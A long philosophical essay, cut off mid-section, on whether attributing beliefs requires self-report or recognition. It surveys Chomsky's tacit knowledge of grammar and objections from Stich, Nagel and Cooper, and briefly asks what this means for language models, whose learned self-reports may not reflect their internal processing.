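# Are self-reports necessary for attributing beliefs to a system?

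## What would it mean to believe something one cannot report?

We usually find out what people believe by asking them. Philosophers disagree about whether a person, an animal or a machine can have a belief that it can neither state nor recognise as its own. In this debate, a self-report is any statement a system makes about its own mental states or processes, including a "yes" to someone else's description of them.

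The modern dispute began in linguistics. Samet's *Tacit Knowledge* (1980), a dissertation defending the idea that people know things they cannot report, discusses the short question that English speakers often add to a statement, as in "John will go, won't he?" To form the question, a speaker repeats the auxiliary verb ("will"), switches it from positive to negative, and adds a pronoun that matches the subject. If the statement has no auxiliary, the speaker supplies a form of "do": "John left, didn't he?" Native speakers do this without effort, but most could not say how. Linguists of the period wrote the rule in an even stranger form, as a string of symbols for tense, negation, a noun phrase and a class of verbs, with instructions for rearranging them.

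Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), held that speakers nevertheless know such rules. He claimed that every speaker has internalised a generative grammar, a system of rules that explicitly assigns structures to the sentences of the language. Speakers need not be aware of the rules, may be unable to become aware of them, and may say false things about them, because most of the processes involved lie "far beyond the level of actual or even potential consciousness". Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. The word "potential" makes the claim a strong one. A linguist can explain the rule for "won't he?" to a speaker, who will then understand it, but as Samet reads the claim, the speaker would still be unaware that he has been applying this rule all along.

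Chomsky also describes tacit knowledge that people can become aware of more easily. Few people who hear "I had a book stolen" notice that it has at least three meanings. Someone may have stolen the speaker's book, the speaker may have hired a thief to steal one, or the speaker may have nearly got away with stealing one himself. Longer sentences make each meaning plain, and Chomsky thinks they do so by making evident an intuition that was obscure before, without teaching the hearer anything new about English. But the hearer becomes aware only of a fact about one sentence and not of the rules behind its three meanings, so examples like this give little reason to expect that speakers could come to recognise the rules.

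### The cyclist

A sceptic can accept the linguist's whole grammar and still deny that speakers know it. A complicated set of equations describes how a cyclist rounds a corner without falling, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out, she doesn't need to know them. Perhaps the rule for "won't he?" likewise describes what speakers do without their knowing it. This hypothesis is simpler, so anyone who claims that speakers also know the rule must argue for it.

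Samet discusses an example from Robert Schwartz that illustrates the sceptic's point. A machine marks dense spheres with a plus sign and less dense ones with a minus sign. An observer could use the formulas for volume and density to describe exactly what it does. But the machine might contain nothing except a liquid of density 1.0, in which the denser spheres sink and the less dense ones float. In that case, the formulas fit the machine's output perfectly but play no part in producing it.

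The philosopher Gilbert Harman used the cyclist against Chomsky. He thought Chomsky had confused knowing how to do something with knowing that something is the case, and he asked why, if speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar, cyclists do not have tacit knowledge of mechanics. Chomsky at first denied that knowledge of language is a skill like cycling. He later gave the better answer that we should credit speakers with knowledge of the rules if doing so helps explain how they use language, and should not credit cyclists with knowledge of mechanics if doing so does not help explain how they ride. Samet finds this too vague. One could explain riding by supposing that the cyclist takes in the corner, applies the principles of mechanics and sends the result to her muscles. Some physicists know mechanics and cannot ride a bicycle, but this does not distinguish the two cases, since an archaeologist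 may have studied the grammar of an ancient language without being able to use it.

Chomsky's claim remains a viable hypothesis about what explains speech after the comparison. But correct behaviour alone cannot establish it, and we cannot turn next to speakers' own reports, as we normally would, because the claim concerns something they cannot report.

### From knowledge to belief

Chomsky wrote about knowledge, which on most views entails belief, as Samet notes. For example, a person who knows that Paris is in France also believes it. If the entailment holds and speakers know the rule for "won't he?", then they believe a rule that they have never expressed and perhaps never could. An objection to unreportable belief is therefore also an objection to tacit knowledge.

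There are ways to block the inference from knowing a language to believing its rules. If Harman is right that knowing a language is an ability, a speaker may have it without believing any rule, as a swimmer may swim without believing any theory of buoyancy. Chomsky doubted that "knowing how" and "knowing that" cover all kinds of knowledge. Dupre reports in *Innateness and Language* that most recent discussion of the principles children supposedly bring to language learning from birth has moved away from the older picture of innate knowledge of facts. Linguists now tend to assume constraints on how a language system can develop, and such constraints need not represent anything, so they are hardly candidates for belief. These arguments might take much of grammar out of the debate, but none of them shows that a state which is a candidate for belief must be reportable.

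In *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971), Stephen Stich gave another argument against tacit knowledge. He concluded that there is nothing, or at least nothing interesting, that every speaker of a natural language must know. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the supposed knowledge of grammar with ordinary knowledge. Stich observed that when people know something, they have commonly thought about it or been aware of it at some time. They will assert it if asked, provided that they are honest and psychologically normal. "More basic still", they can understand some statement that expresses it. But the typical speaker has never thought about the rule for "won't he?", will not assert it, and could not understand the linguist's statement of it without lessons.

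How much that proves depends on whether Stich's list gives necessary conditions for knowledge or only describes the typical case. Johnston (1977), replying to Stich, took the items as necessary conditions for knowledge in general. Stich's word "commonly" suggests the weaker reading, on which an untypical case could still be knowledge. The word fits best with the items about reflection and assertion. Stich called the capacity to understand more basic, so a defender of tacit knowledge probably has more to explain if that capacity is missing. The list also doesn't require people to talk about themselves. Someone who answers "Paris is in France" does all the asserting Stich meant without saying anything about her own mind.

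### Three claims about self-report

People who link belief to self-report may mean quite different things. In the most demanding version, belief requires avowal, which means stating the belief as one's own, unprompted or when asked, without inferring it from evidence about oneself. Samet thinks that nobody holds this view in its bare form, and counterexamples are easy to find. People keep their beliefs when they are asleep or paralysed, when they have lost their speech through brain damage, and when they have a name on the tip of their tongue.

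A more cautious claim is that belief requires at least the possibility of recognition. The believer may be unable to state the belief, but must be able to accept it as what he believed when somebody else states it. Samet imagines a game-show contestant who insists that he knows who discovered the Pacific Ocean but cannot think of the name. Time runs out, and the host says "Balboa". If the contestant looks puzzled, we are inclined to say that he was wrong about knowing it. If he groans and pulls his hair, we may grant that he knew it all along. Thomas Nagel proposed a version in which the recognition must come "from the inside", not from observing one's own behaviour.

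It is not always clear what should count as recognition. Samet gives the example of someone who is familiar with John Coltrane's recording of "My Favorite Things" and learns, in a lesson on time signatures, that it is in 3/4 time, while most other versions are not. The listener may say that he always knew the Coltrane version was different and only lacked the words. Samet finds it hard to say whether the listener already believed that it was in 3/4 time. The same doubt would arise about a speaker who had to learn the vocabulary of linguistics before she could consider a rule of grammar.

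The third claim is that self-report is only evidence of belief, though it can be very strong evidence. Samet suggests that when people express a belief, they create a presumption that they have it, much as the law presumes innocence. Other evidence can overturn that presumption, or establish a belief the person says nothing about. Chomsky similarly held that a theory of vision should explain what people see, not what they say they see, though what they say may be compelling evidence for the theory. Someone who treats self-reports as evidence can rely on them heavily and still deny that they are necessary for belief. Anyone who calls them necessary is accepting the avowal claim or the recognition claim.

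### Having a belief and attributing one

What it takes to have a belief is a different question from what would justify someone else in attributing one, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the contestant had suffered a stroke a second before the host read out the answer. Up to that moment he would have known the name just as well as he did in the original story, but nobody would have had good grounds for saying so. In the original story, his groan gave the host evidence of knowledge he already had. So even a successful argument that nobody can justifiably attribute a belief without a self-report would leave open whether such beliefs exist, unless it came with a theory of belief that links having a belief to others being justified in attributing it.

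It also matters whether a requirement applies to believers or to beliefs. Some philosophers have argued that creatures without language have no beliefs, or have them only in a secondary sense, which would exclude dogs and young infants. Samet thinks the burden of proof lies with these philosophers. More importantly, he replies that their view would not rule out tacit knowledge even if it were right. It requires only that a believer have a language, and English speakers have one. To rule out tacit knowledge, a critic needs the much stronger thesis that a subject can at least recognise a statement of each thing she believes. That thesis does not follow from the fact that speakers can report many of their beliefs.

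### What a statement is about

The word "report" covers several kinds of statement. A first-order assertion, such as "Paris is in France", may express a belief, but it describes the world rather than the belief. A self-ascription, such as "I believe that Paris is in France", is about the speaker, as is a report of how the speaker reached an answer, such as "I remembered it from a map at school." Only the last two are self-reports in the sense defined above.

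English speakers can make three kinds of statement about their own language. A speaker may say that "John will go, won't he?" is right and "John will go, doesn't he?" is wrong. This is a claim about English, even though she relies on her own ear to make it, and such judgements are a large part of linguists' evidence. She may add that she believes it, which in conversation often only softens the claim. If she then explains that she chose "won't he" because it is more polite, she is making a claim about the process that led to her choice. Chomsky warned that speakers' views about their own behaviour and competence may be in error. But a mistake about the process would not cast doubt on her judgement of the sentence or show that she lacks the belief she ascribed to herself. Anyone who argues that a system lacks beliefs because its self-reports are unreliable therefore has to specify which kind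 of statement is unreliable.

### Why language models make the question harder

A language model is a computer program, now usually a large neural network, that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that store what the model has learned and normally stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from the weights and the text it is processing. If a model has beliefs, it has them because of its weights, its activations and the behaviour that these produce.

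Animals may have beliefs they cannot report, and so may human speakers about the grammar of their language, but a language model readily produces reports. It can produce the sentence "Paris is in France", a claim to believe it, and an explanation of how it arrived at the answer. Because it learned from text in which people say such things about themselves, it could produce the same sentences whether or not they describe any state of the model. The same difficulty arises with tag questions. Given "John will go", a model can supply "won't he?", and it can also state the rule correctly if a user asks. It may have learned the statement from grammar books in its training text, while a quite different process in the network produces the "won't he?". Chomsky's speaker, if he is right about her, follows a rule she cannot state, whereas a model's correct statement of the rule may reveal nothing about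 how it forms the question.

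## What did Nagel claim about recognition from the inside?

Nagel (1969), in *Linguistics and Epistemology*, asked what would follow for the theory of knowledge if Chomsky was right about how children learn language, without discussing whether he was right. He started by asking how the concept of knowledge could enter into Chomsky's hypotheses. Stich's *What Every Speaker Knows* quotes him as holding that the use of language involves beliefs, such as the belief that a certain combination of words is a sentence. Speakers can report such beliefs. But Nagel thought it obvious that they also know "something more general", namely rules, and most speakers cannot state those. For guidance he turned to the unconscious knowledge that psychoanalysts attribute to their patients, a case in which we already credit people with knowledge they cannot state.

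### The patient

In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel says that psychoanalysts do not attribute an unconscious belief or motive to a patient simply because it would make sense of what the patient says and does. The patient may deny having it, but if the analyst states the attribution clearly enough, in the right circumstances, the patient can usually be brought to see that it expresses something he knows or feels. Nagel adds that the patient has to recognise "the rightness of the attribution from the inside", rather than reach this conclusion merely by observing his own responses and behaviour.

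Samet gives an example of a patient who fails to do this. A therapist tells the man that he has an inferiority complex about his weight and that he believes people think less of him because he is fat. The man denies it, since he thinks of himself as fat and lovable. The therapist then points out that he wears an uncomfortable girdle, tends to choose friends who are at least as heavy as he is, and lies about his weight when asked. Ninety-nine per cent of patients with similar symptoms turned out to have the complex. The man eventually gives in because he can't think of another explanation for the symptoms.

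This patient has reasoned well, but any observer with the same evidence could have reasoned the same way about him. He never has the experience of realising that this is what has been bothering him all along. As Samet reads Nagel, the therapist's attribution is therefore premature. A patient who did have that experience might use the same words ("You're right, I do believe that"), so the difference lies in how the two came to accept the diagnosis. Researchers have tried to draw a similar distinction in experiments on whether language models have access to their own states.

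### From patients to plurals

Nagel thinks we have good reason to speak of knowledge and belief wherever this sort of recognition is possible, even if nobody has yet stated what the person knows, or ever will. He observes that accurate statements of grammatical rules often give speakers the same sense of recognition that a patient feels when an analyst puts a repressed thought into words. His example, as Samet reports it, is the rule that English nouns usually form their plural by adding "s", with "man" among the exceptions. A speaker who has followed this rule for years may feel, on first hearing it, that she already knew it. Nagel concludes that we may credit speakers with knowledge of such rules.

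The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as an argument from a phenomenon to its explanation. The speaker feels "I knew it all along", and we can make adequate sense of that feeling only by supposing that she did know it. If so, the argument's strength depends on how well this explanation compares with others.

Even if an argument of this kind succeeded, it would support a weaker claim than Chomsky's. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave who has never studied geometry and draws geometrical knowledge out of him. Samet points out that the slave's knowledge is unconscious at first but potentially conscious, because questioning can make it conscious. Nagel's speaker is like the slave, because he can recognise the rule once he hears it. Samet reserves "tacit" for the knowledge in Chomsky's stronger claim, which no questioning could make conscious, so a rule that speakers can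 recognise is not tacit in Samet's sense.

### What does Nagel assert?

Nagel's principle is that possible recognition gives us good reason to attribute a belief. This makes possible recognition a sufficient condition for the attribution, or something slightly weaker, since other evidence can outweigh a good reason. In stating the principle, he does not say that we should withhold the attribution when recognition is impossible, but Samet thinks that he "also seems to hold the converse", which would make possible recognition a necessary condition as well. On that view, a speaker who could never recognise a rule does not know it, and we can say at most that it describes what she does.

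Nagel's remarks about psychoanalysis give some support to Samet's reading. Nagel denies that analysts rely only on how well an attribution fits the patient's behaviour, and the only other basis he mentions is the patient's recognition of the belief. He also calls it "essential" that the patient's acknowledgement not rest merely on observing himself. But this second remark may only explain what he means by recognition, without implying that every unconscious belief must pass the test. He also says that the analyst can make the belief conscious "at least partly", and that it is "usually possible" to bring the patient to recognise it. "Usually" would be an odd word to use in stating a strict requirement.

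Samet noticed these qualifications and suggested a way to reconcile them with the requirement. Perhaps Nagel thinks that some successful recognitions show that a whole field, such as psychoanalysis, is suitable for attributing unconscious beliefs. Analysts could then attribute them freely, including some that the patient never recognises. But this would weaken the requirement so much that it would no longer threaten Chomsky. If grammar counts as one field, speakers' recognition of the plural rule would entitle linguists to credit them with the rule for "won't he?" too, whether or not anyone recognises it.

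The more cautious reading is therefore better. Nagel asserts that possible recognition is a good reason to attribute a belief, and a critic who wants the stronger claim has to argue for it independently. If recognition is only a good reason, speakers who fail to recognise a rule may still believe it, and a linguist may look for evidence other than self-reports. If recognition is necessary, Chomsky was wrong about every rule that speakers could not become conscious of, as David Cooper later argued. Nagel meant to support the claim that speakers know grammatical rules, but Samet calls his sympathies misplaced because his premises are more useful to Chomsky's opponents.

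### Does recognition show that the belief was there before?

A person may feel that she recognises a belief in herself when someone else has in fact suggested it to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes a woman, Kate, whose therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. She believes him because she trusts his insight. This is not yet a counterexample to Nagel, because Kate relies on what the therapist says and recognises nothing from the inside. But if the sessions continued for months, she might start to feel that she had distrusted her mother all along, and the feeling might be just as vivid as if the therapist had been right.

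Nagel could reply that nobody can recognise a distrust that never existed, so Kate only seems to recognise hers. That would protect his principle, since genuine recognition would guarantee that the belief was there. But neither Kate nor her therapist could use the principle to find out what she believed, because they could not tell from the feeling alone whether her recognition was genuine.

New learning can also feel like recognition, as it may have for Samet's Coltrane listener. To find out whether he already believed that the recording was in 3/4 time, we could ask what he could do before the lesson. If he could count the beats in threes and would have noticed at once if the drummer had switched to fours, the lesson probably gave him a name for something he had already grasped. If he could only hear that the recordings sounded different, his earlier belief was vaguer, and the lesson taught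 him what the difference was. He might say "I always knew that" in either case, so his earlier abilities are better evidence of what he believed than his feeling of recognition.

The plural rule raises the same doubt in a simpler form. Samet thinks it is an open question whether an ordinary speaker recognises the rule from the inside or just sees that it is an obvious regularity in her speech. When she hears the rule, she can run through "dogs", "cats" and "houses" in her head in a second or two, perhaps hardly noticing, and find that they all fit. If so, she has inferred the rule from evidence about how she talks, which is what Nagel said recognition must not be. She may also have learned the rule at school. Her recognition would then be genuine, and she would have believed the rule beforehand, but it would not be evidence about whether speakers who were never taught the rule believe it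 too.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that the knowledge people show when they reflect on their language may play no part when they speak it. An interviewer could establish before a race that a cyclist knows all about his bicycle's mechanics, but it wouldn't follow that he uses this knowledge while he rides. Similarly, a speaker might have known the plural rule before anyone stated it to her and still not use it when she says "dogs". This is a serious problem for explaining speech by the rules that speakers know. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that she believes the rule, since people have many beliefs that play no part in what they are doing at the time.

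Recognition can still be evidence of a prior belief. Suppose the patient with the girdle suddenly remembers turning down an invitation to the beach because he was afraid of what people would say, and a friend confirms the story. The therapist didn't know about the invitation, so could not have suggested it. Recognition that brings out new details like this is hard to explain unless the patient already had the belief. A bare "yes, that's right" is much weaker evidence, and it is often all a speaker can offer when she hears a rule of grammar.

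### Does belief require recognition?

If we take Nagel to hold that a believer must be able to recognize the belief, his only support for this requirement is the comparison with psychoanalysis. Samet replies that Freud imposed no such requirement. Samet examined two essays in which Freud defended the idea of the unconscious and found that neither makes the patient's recognition a condition for attributing an unconscious state.

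Freud defended the unconscious in two ways. First, he replied to people who thought mental states were conscious by definition. He said they were either assuming what they had to prove or proposing a convention about the word "mental", which could not be refuted but was thoroughly impractical. Second, he argued that unconscious mental acts help explain conscious ones. Many conscious acts seem disconnected and make no sense if we insist that every mental act is conscious, but they form a clear pattern once we add the unconscious acts we infer. Freud considered this gain in understanding a perfectly good reason to go beyond what we directly experience.

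Freud said that we attribute unconscious states to ourselves by the same reasoning we use to attribute consciousness to other people. We cannot observe their consciousness, but we suppose that they are conscious because this makes sense of their behaviour. Elsewhere he went further and held that all mental processes are in themselves unconscious, and that we perceive them through consciousness much as we perceive the outside world through the senses. Samet concludes that we then need to explain why some mental states become conscious, not why others don't.

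Samet thinks that Nagel confused what a patient needs to recover with what an analyst needs to be right about him. Treatment may well succeed only if the patient comes to recognise his unconscious beliefs from the inside. But a therapist who becomes convinced that a patient's resistance is too strong for him ever to do so does not withdraw the diagnosis. She may even have used the diagnosis to predict the resistance. Freud separated therapy from theory when he wrote that psychoanalysis would remain justified as an instrument of research even if it could not treat any kind of mental illness.

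This removes the support that Nagel might have drawn from Freud, but it does not show that Freud's own attributions were justified. Samet, like Nagel, assumes that psychoanalytic attributions are legitimate, though he acknowledges that not everyone agrees. A critic might say that the patient's recognition was a valuable check on the analyst, who without it can count both agreement and denial in his own favour. Requiring some independent evidence for the attribution would meet this worry, and that evidence need not be the patient's recognition. An analyst could, for example, predict how the patient will behave in a new situation and check whether the prediction is right.

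A defender of Nagel might also object that Freud's reasoning does not carry over to grammar. Freud could say that many states are unconscious because the patient represses them, but Chomsky has no such explanation for our ignorance of grammatical rules. A patient also normally has the concepts he needs to formulate his repressed beliefs, while a speaker may have no concept of an auxiliary verb. Samet answers that Freud did not attribute everything unconscious to repression and even allowed for inherited mental formations, comparable to instinct in animals. He also replies that Freud's theory of infantile sexuality faces the same difficulty about concepts as Chomsky's theory of grammar. The first answer is convincing, but the second shows only that Freud has the problem too, which critics may take as a reason to doubt both theories.

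The comparison with psychoanalysis has another weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stich's objection that speakers may recognise a few simple rules, but probably cannot recognise the ones linguists actually propose, because these are too abstract, complex and technical. Samet agrees, and says that anyone who has studied syntax knows that people rarely, if ever, recognise a rule from the inside. He thinks that Nagel's choice of example misled him, because the rule about adding "s" is quite unlike most of what linguists put into a grammar, and the rule for "won't he?" is more typical.

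Stich's claim about what speakers can actually do contradicts Nagel's observation that grammatical rules "often" produce a sense of recognition, but it leaves open whether belief requires recognition. If belief does require it, speakers do not know most of the grammar of their language. If recognition is only a good reason to attribute belief, we need another reason to attribute belief in most grammatical rules.

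Samet adds an argument against letting recognition decide such matters. If it did, linguists could test any proposed rule by showing it to someone with the right training and asking whether she recognised it. The obvious people to ask would be linguists themselves, and their answers would be authoritative. But one linguist might recognise a rule that another did not, even if both spoke English in the same way. Then either one knows a rule that the other lacks or one is wrong about herself, and we could decide between these explanations only with further evidence about how the two produce and understand sentences.

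### What is possible in principle?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording of Nagel's principle requires only that recognition be possible "in principle", a phrase Samet omits when he quotes it. A speaker who cannot recognise a rule today might recognise it after a long course in linguistics. This could be offered as a reply to Stich, but the principle gives absurd results if we can change the speaker as much as we like.

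Samet mentions the view that a speaker conforms to the grammar of her language as a boulder conforms to the law of gravity, without knowing it. We would have no reason to say that actual rocks believe anything about gravity even if someone replied, perhaps correctly, that a clever enough rock would recognise the law as the rule it had been following all along. We would have to give the rock a mind before it could recognise the law, and its recognition would depend on what we had given it.

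The natural remedy is to hold the subject's existing mental states fixed and ask whether one of them would explain the recognition. We may remove obstacles, such as fear, distraction or a missing vocabulary, but we may not add the belief itself. The principle then no longer applies to rocks but still gives sensible results for human beings. Samet imagines a man, Jones, whose memories of war are so traumatic that he would have a nervous breakdown before he recalled them. In practice Jones will never recognise these memories. But if we removed his fear, the memories he already has would explain his recognition, so it is possible in the relevant sense.

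The rule for "won't he?" is harder to classify. If a missing vocabulary were the only obstacle, students of syntax should recognise the rule once they had learned the vocabulary, and by Samet's account they hardly ever do. A defender of Chomsky could reply that the mind is also organised so that its grammatical rules never reach consciousness. If we may remove that obstacle too, every rule that is really in the speaker's mind passes automatically, and the test excludes nothing Chomsky wanted to include. If we may not, the rule fails, but only because we have decided that a state permanently closed to consciousness cannot be a belief. Nagel's phrase does not specify which obstacles we may remove, so the requirement cannot settle whether speakers believe such a rule without a separate reason for drawing the line in one place rather than the other.

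## How did Cooper turn recognition into an argument against tacit knowledge?

The British philosopher David Cooper agreed with Nagel that recognition from the inside matters, but concluded that speakers do not know the rules of a generative grammar. In *Knowledge of Language* (1975), he also tried to explain why a believer must be able to recognise the belief, which Nagel had supported only by a comparison with psychoanalysis. In the passages that Samet quotes, Cooper argues roughly as follows:

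1. We may credit someone with knowing a rule only if she avows it, or is ready to acknowledge it from the inside once somebody states it.
2. Speakers typically do neither with the rules of a generative grammar.
3. So we may not, in general, credit speakers with knowing those rules.

On Samet's reading of Nagel, he and Cooper share the first premise but disagree about the facts. Nagel was thinking of simple rules, like the one for plurals, while Cooper was thinking of rules like the one for tag questions such as "won't he?". If Nagel meant only that recognition is a good reason to attribute knowledge, Cooper added the claim that attributing knowledge is never justified without recognition.

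The word "typically" limits the conclusion. Someone who does recognise the plural rule may know it, for all that Cooper argues.

Showing when we may attribute knowledge does not usually establish who has it. Cooper tries to close this gap by calling avowal and acknowledgement "criteria" for knowledge. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein distinguish criteria from symptoms. A sore throat is a symptom of a streptococcal infection, while the presence of the bacteria is the criterion for having one. Cooper denies that unconscious knowledge is ordinary knowledge hidden from view, the way a table behind a curtain is an ordinary table that nobody can see. So if a speaker meets neither criterion, Cooper sees no reason to suppose that she has the knowledge anyway.

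### How far does "know" stretch?

Cooper's standard case of knowing a rule is a person who can state it here and now, and he counts other cases as knowledge if they are similar enough. One chess player can state, when asked, the rule that she may not castle (a special move with the king and a rook) while her king is in check. Another has forgotten the rule for a moment. A third cannot put it into words, but when she reads it in a book, she says that this is the rule she has been following. Cooper sees a "fairly smooth progression" through cases like these, and he is willing to stretch the words "know" and "believe" to cover them all. A fourth player never castles out of check, but when she reads the rule, she says that it is news to her. She behaves as if she knew the rule, but Cooper thinks that this gives her "too tenuous a link" with the standard case.

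Cooper's wording is looser than Nagel's at one point. He says that a person who acknowledges a rule accepts that her behaviour has accorded with it, but she could discover that just by remembering how she has behaved. Samet infers from the context that Cooper means recognition from the inside.

The progression covers many everyday cases well. Samet mentions a person who denies knowing any dates in the history of philosophy and then suddenly remembers that Kant died in 1804, and a pianist who plays a song fluently after thinking he had forgotten the chords. Cooper can say that both knew all along, since the pianist would presumably acknowledge the chords if someone named them. But they once learned these things consciously. Speakers of English were never aware of learning the rule for "won't he?", so a lapse of memory does not explain why they cannot state it.

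Samet objects that the progression is smooth only because Cooper arranges the cases by how readily people can put their knowledge into words. Tacit knowledge has no place on that scale, but nobody had claimed it did. If Cooper takes the scale to include every kind of knowledge, he assumes what he has to prove. Samet adds that we can connect almost any two things by a smooth progression if we can choose how to compare them.

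For example, we could rank people by how reliably they follow the rule. A native speaker who has formed thousands of tag questions correctly would rank near the top, and a foreign student who can recite the rule but always says "isn't it?" would rank near the bottom. Yet most of us would say the student knows the rule, so this scale does not match how we use "know" either. In the standard case, a person can state the rule, follows it, and notices when others break it. Cooper has to explain why only the ability to state the rule, or at least to acknowledge it, is necessary. Samet points out that Cooper offers no general theory of how we may extend a word beyond its standard cases.

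The chess player who has never heard of the rule seems to support Cooper, at least if she has played only a few games. It is much less clear that she doesn't know the rule if she has played thousands, has passed up illegal castling even when it would have saved her, and protests when an opponent tries it, though she cannot say what is wrong with the move. English speakers are in a similar position, because they also object to "John will go, doesn't he?" when somebody else says it.

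### The unfamiliar chair

Samet also thinks that Cooper confuses two meanings of "paradigm", Cooper's word for the standard case. A paradigm may be a stereotype, like the picture of a chair in a dictionary, or it may be any case to which a word applies in its ordinary sense, as opposed to an extended one. Suppose a designer makes a chair out of plastic tubing and canvas. It looks nothing like the picture, but it is just as much a chair, and we call it one in the ordinary sense of the word. A historian of furniture might even find it easier to trace a smooth progression from a plain wooden chair to a Chippendale table, which is not a chair, than to the designer's chair.

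The same seems to be true of knowledge when people differ only in how fast they remember. If one person remembers a rule at once and another needs a minute, we say that both knew it in the same sense. We also would not say that someone who needed two minutes had "remembered" it in a new sense of the word. Samet concludes that a case may be far from the stereotype and still be knowledge in the full sense.

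Cooper could accept this about lapses of memory, and even about the player who recognises the rule when she reads it. He would then have drawn the boundary of the ordinary sense in the wrong place, but he could still exclude people who recognise nothing. The comparison with a chair does not refute this revised view, because it leaves room for tacit beliefs without giving us a reason to think there are any. We can tell that the tubing and canvas make a chair because people can sit on it, as the designer intended. We would need to know what a belief has to do before we could decide in the same way whether a speaker believes a rule she cannot recognise.

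### "Neither innate nor ideas"

A critic could avoid these disputes about similarity by claiming that the connection with consciousness is part of what words like "belief" and "idea" mean. Samet finds something like this in a dialogue by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was criticising Chomsky's revival of the theory of innate ideas. A defender of the theory admits that the ideas are not usually conscious. The sceptic supposes that they must then be subconscious, and that their owner could bring them to full consciousness. When the defender denies even that, and says he may have to discover his own innate ideas by the same methods other people would use, the sceptic replies that they seem to be "neither innate nor ideas".

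Goodman's defender is in the same position as the patient who accepted his therapist's diagnosis because it explained the girdle. If someone can learn about an idea in her own mind only as a stranger could, we can fairly ask in what sense the idea is hers. But Goodman's sceptic only says that he is puzzled, and Samet could find no real argument that ideas or beliefs must by definition be open to consciousness. Samet compares the view with that of the early logical behaviourists, who wanted to explain belief entirely in terms of public behaviour. He finds it strange that they should treat one kind of behaviour, speech, as essential.

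John Locke had made a similar objection to innate ideas in the seventeenth century. According to Lesko's *Innate Ideas* (1978), Locke held that no proposition can be in the mind unless the mind has been conscious of it. Lesko replies that Locke ruled out unconscious knowledge from the start, and so dealt only with the weakest and crudest theories of innateness. Samet makes much the same complaint about Cooper. Unlike Goodman's requirement, Locke's can be met by past consciousness alone. A woman who once knew a fact but has forgotten it beyond recall meets Locke's requirement but not that of Goodman's sceptic. A speaker who has never been aware of the rule for "won't he?", and never could be, meets neither.

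Chomsky could give up the word "idea" without losing much. *Recent contributions to the theory of innate ideas* (Chomsky 1985, first published in 1967) separates the historical question of what Descartes and Leibniz meant from the question of what principles we should suppose a learner's mind contributes to learning. Someone who agrees with Goodman that these principles are not ideas can still think they exist. But if Chomsky also gave up the words "know" and "believe", he would concede Cooper's main point that speakers might have the rules somewhere in their minds without believing them.

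Cooper had also written about innateness, in "Innateness: Old and New" (1972). Chomsky and the philosopher Jerrold Katz, who supervised Samet's dissertation, replied in "On Innateness: A Reply to Cooper" (1975). This was a separate dispute. Chomsky often compared his theory with those of Descartes and Leibniz, and many philosophers thought the comparison misleading. Lesko, for instance, argues that the three were trying to solve different problems. Descartes wanted to explain how a physical body could produce ideas in a non-physical mind, Leibniz how we can know necessary truths, and Chomsky how children learn to speak.

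Even a successful defence of innateness would not answer Cooper's argument from recognition. Samet points out that to call knowledge innate is only to say where it came from, not whether it is tacit. Children have to learn the English rule for "won't he?", so their knowledge of it may be tacit without being innate. And people might be born with knowledge that they can all state. Michael Dummett later separated the two claims in *Objections to Chomsky*, published in the London Review of Books. He thought Chomsky's claim about what is innate was plainly empirical and had no great consequences for philosophy, and he concentrated on the claim that people who have mastered a language have unconscious knowledge.

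### Is explanatory value enough?

Instead of Cooper's progression, Samet proposes that we extend words like "know" and "believe" for the reason Freud gave for positing the unconscious, which is that it helps us explain things. On this proposal, if knowledge of the rule for "won't he?" explains people's speech better than any rival hypothesis, we may say that they know the rule, even if none of them could ever recognise it.

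Cooper has a good answer to this, which is that a state can be indispensable to an explanation without being a belief. When a woman steps out into the sun, her pupils narrow because her nervous system registers the change in brightness. Physiologists need this state to explain the narrowing, but they do not suppose that it happens because she believes that the light is bright. The success of an explanation is a reason to think that the state exists, but we need a further reason to call it a belief.

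Samet accepts a version of this point earlier in his dissertation, where he adapts conditions that the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano set for positing unconscious mental states. Some of the conditions apply to any hypothesis. For example, we must first establish the fact we want to explain, and show that no simpler hypothesis would explain it. Others require unconscious states to resemble conscious ones. We must show that conscious knowledge has the kind of effects we attribute to tacit knowledge, and that any differences between the two are due to the lack of consciousness.

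Samet gives the example of a linguist who consciously knows a grammar and can describe the steps by which it produces a sentence. A native speaker cannot do this, even if she tacitly knows the same grammar. This difference is harmless if it arises only because the linguist is aware of the rules. But we can excuse only so many differences. Samet says that if unconscious desires did not combine with a person's beliefs to affect what he does, we might wonder whether they were desires at all. The term becomes "a misleading metaphor", Samet says, if we cut too many such connections.

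Cooper could use these conditions to argue against tacit knowledge of grammar. The speaker cannot state the rule, does not recognise it, and was never aware of learning it. Samet can reply that we should expect all this if the rule never reaches consciousness. But the speaker may also lack the concept of an auxiliary verb, which was already a problem for the comparison with Freud and is harder to explain in the same way. We would not normally say that a small child believes mortgage rates are rising if she has no idea what a mortgage is. Samet could say that the speaker has the concept tacitly, but he would then have to defend tacit concepts as well as tacit beliefs.

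This objection is stronger than Cooper's original one because it does not assume that every belief must be recognisable. It depends on whether the speaker's relation to the rule is enough like belief in other ways. Cooper also doubted that Samet's kind of explanation could identify the rule, since a different set of rules might produce exactly the same sentences.

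## Without self-report, can we tell which of several equivalent rules a system follows?

Cooper's doubt about identifying the rule arises even for tag questions. Under the familiar rule, a speaker supplies "did" in the tag for "John left" because that sentence has no auxiliary verb. Under another rule, the sentence starts in her mind as "John did leave", and she copies "did" into the tag before merging "did leave" into "left". Both rules give "John left, didn't he?", and they might give the same results for every other tag question too. Philosophers call two sets of rules extensionally equivalent if they yield the same outputs.

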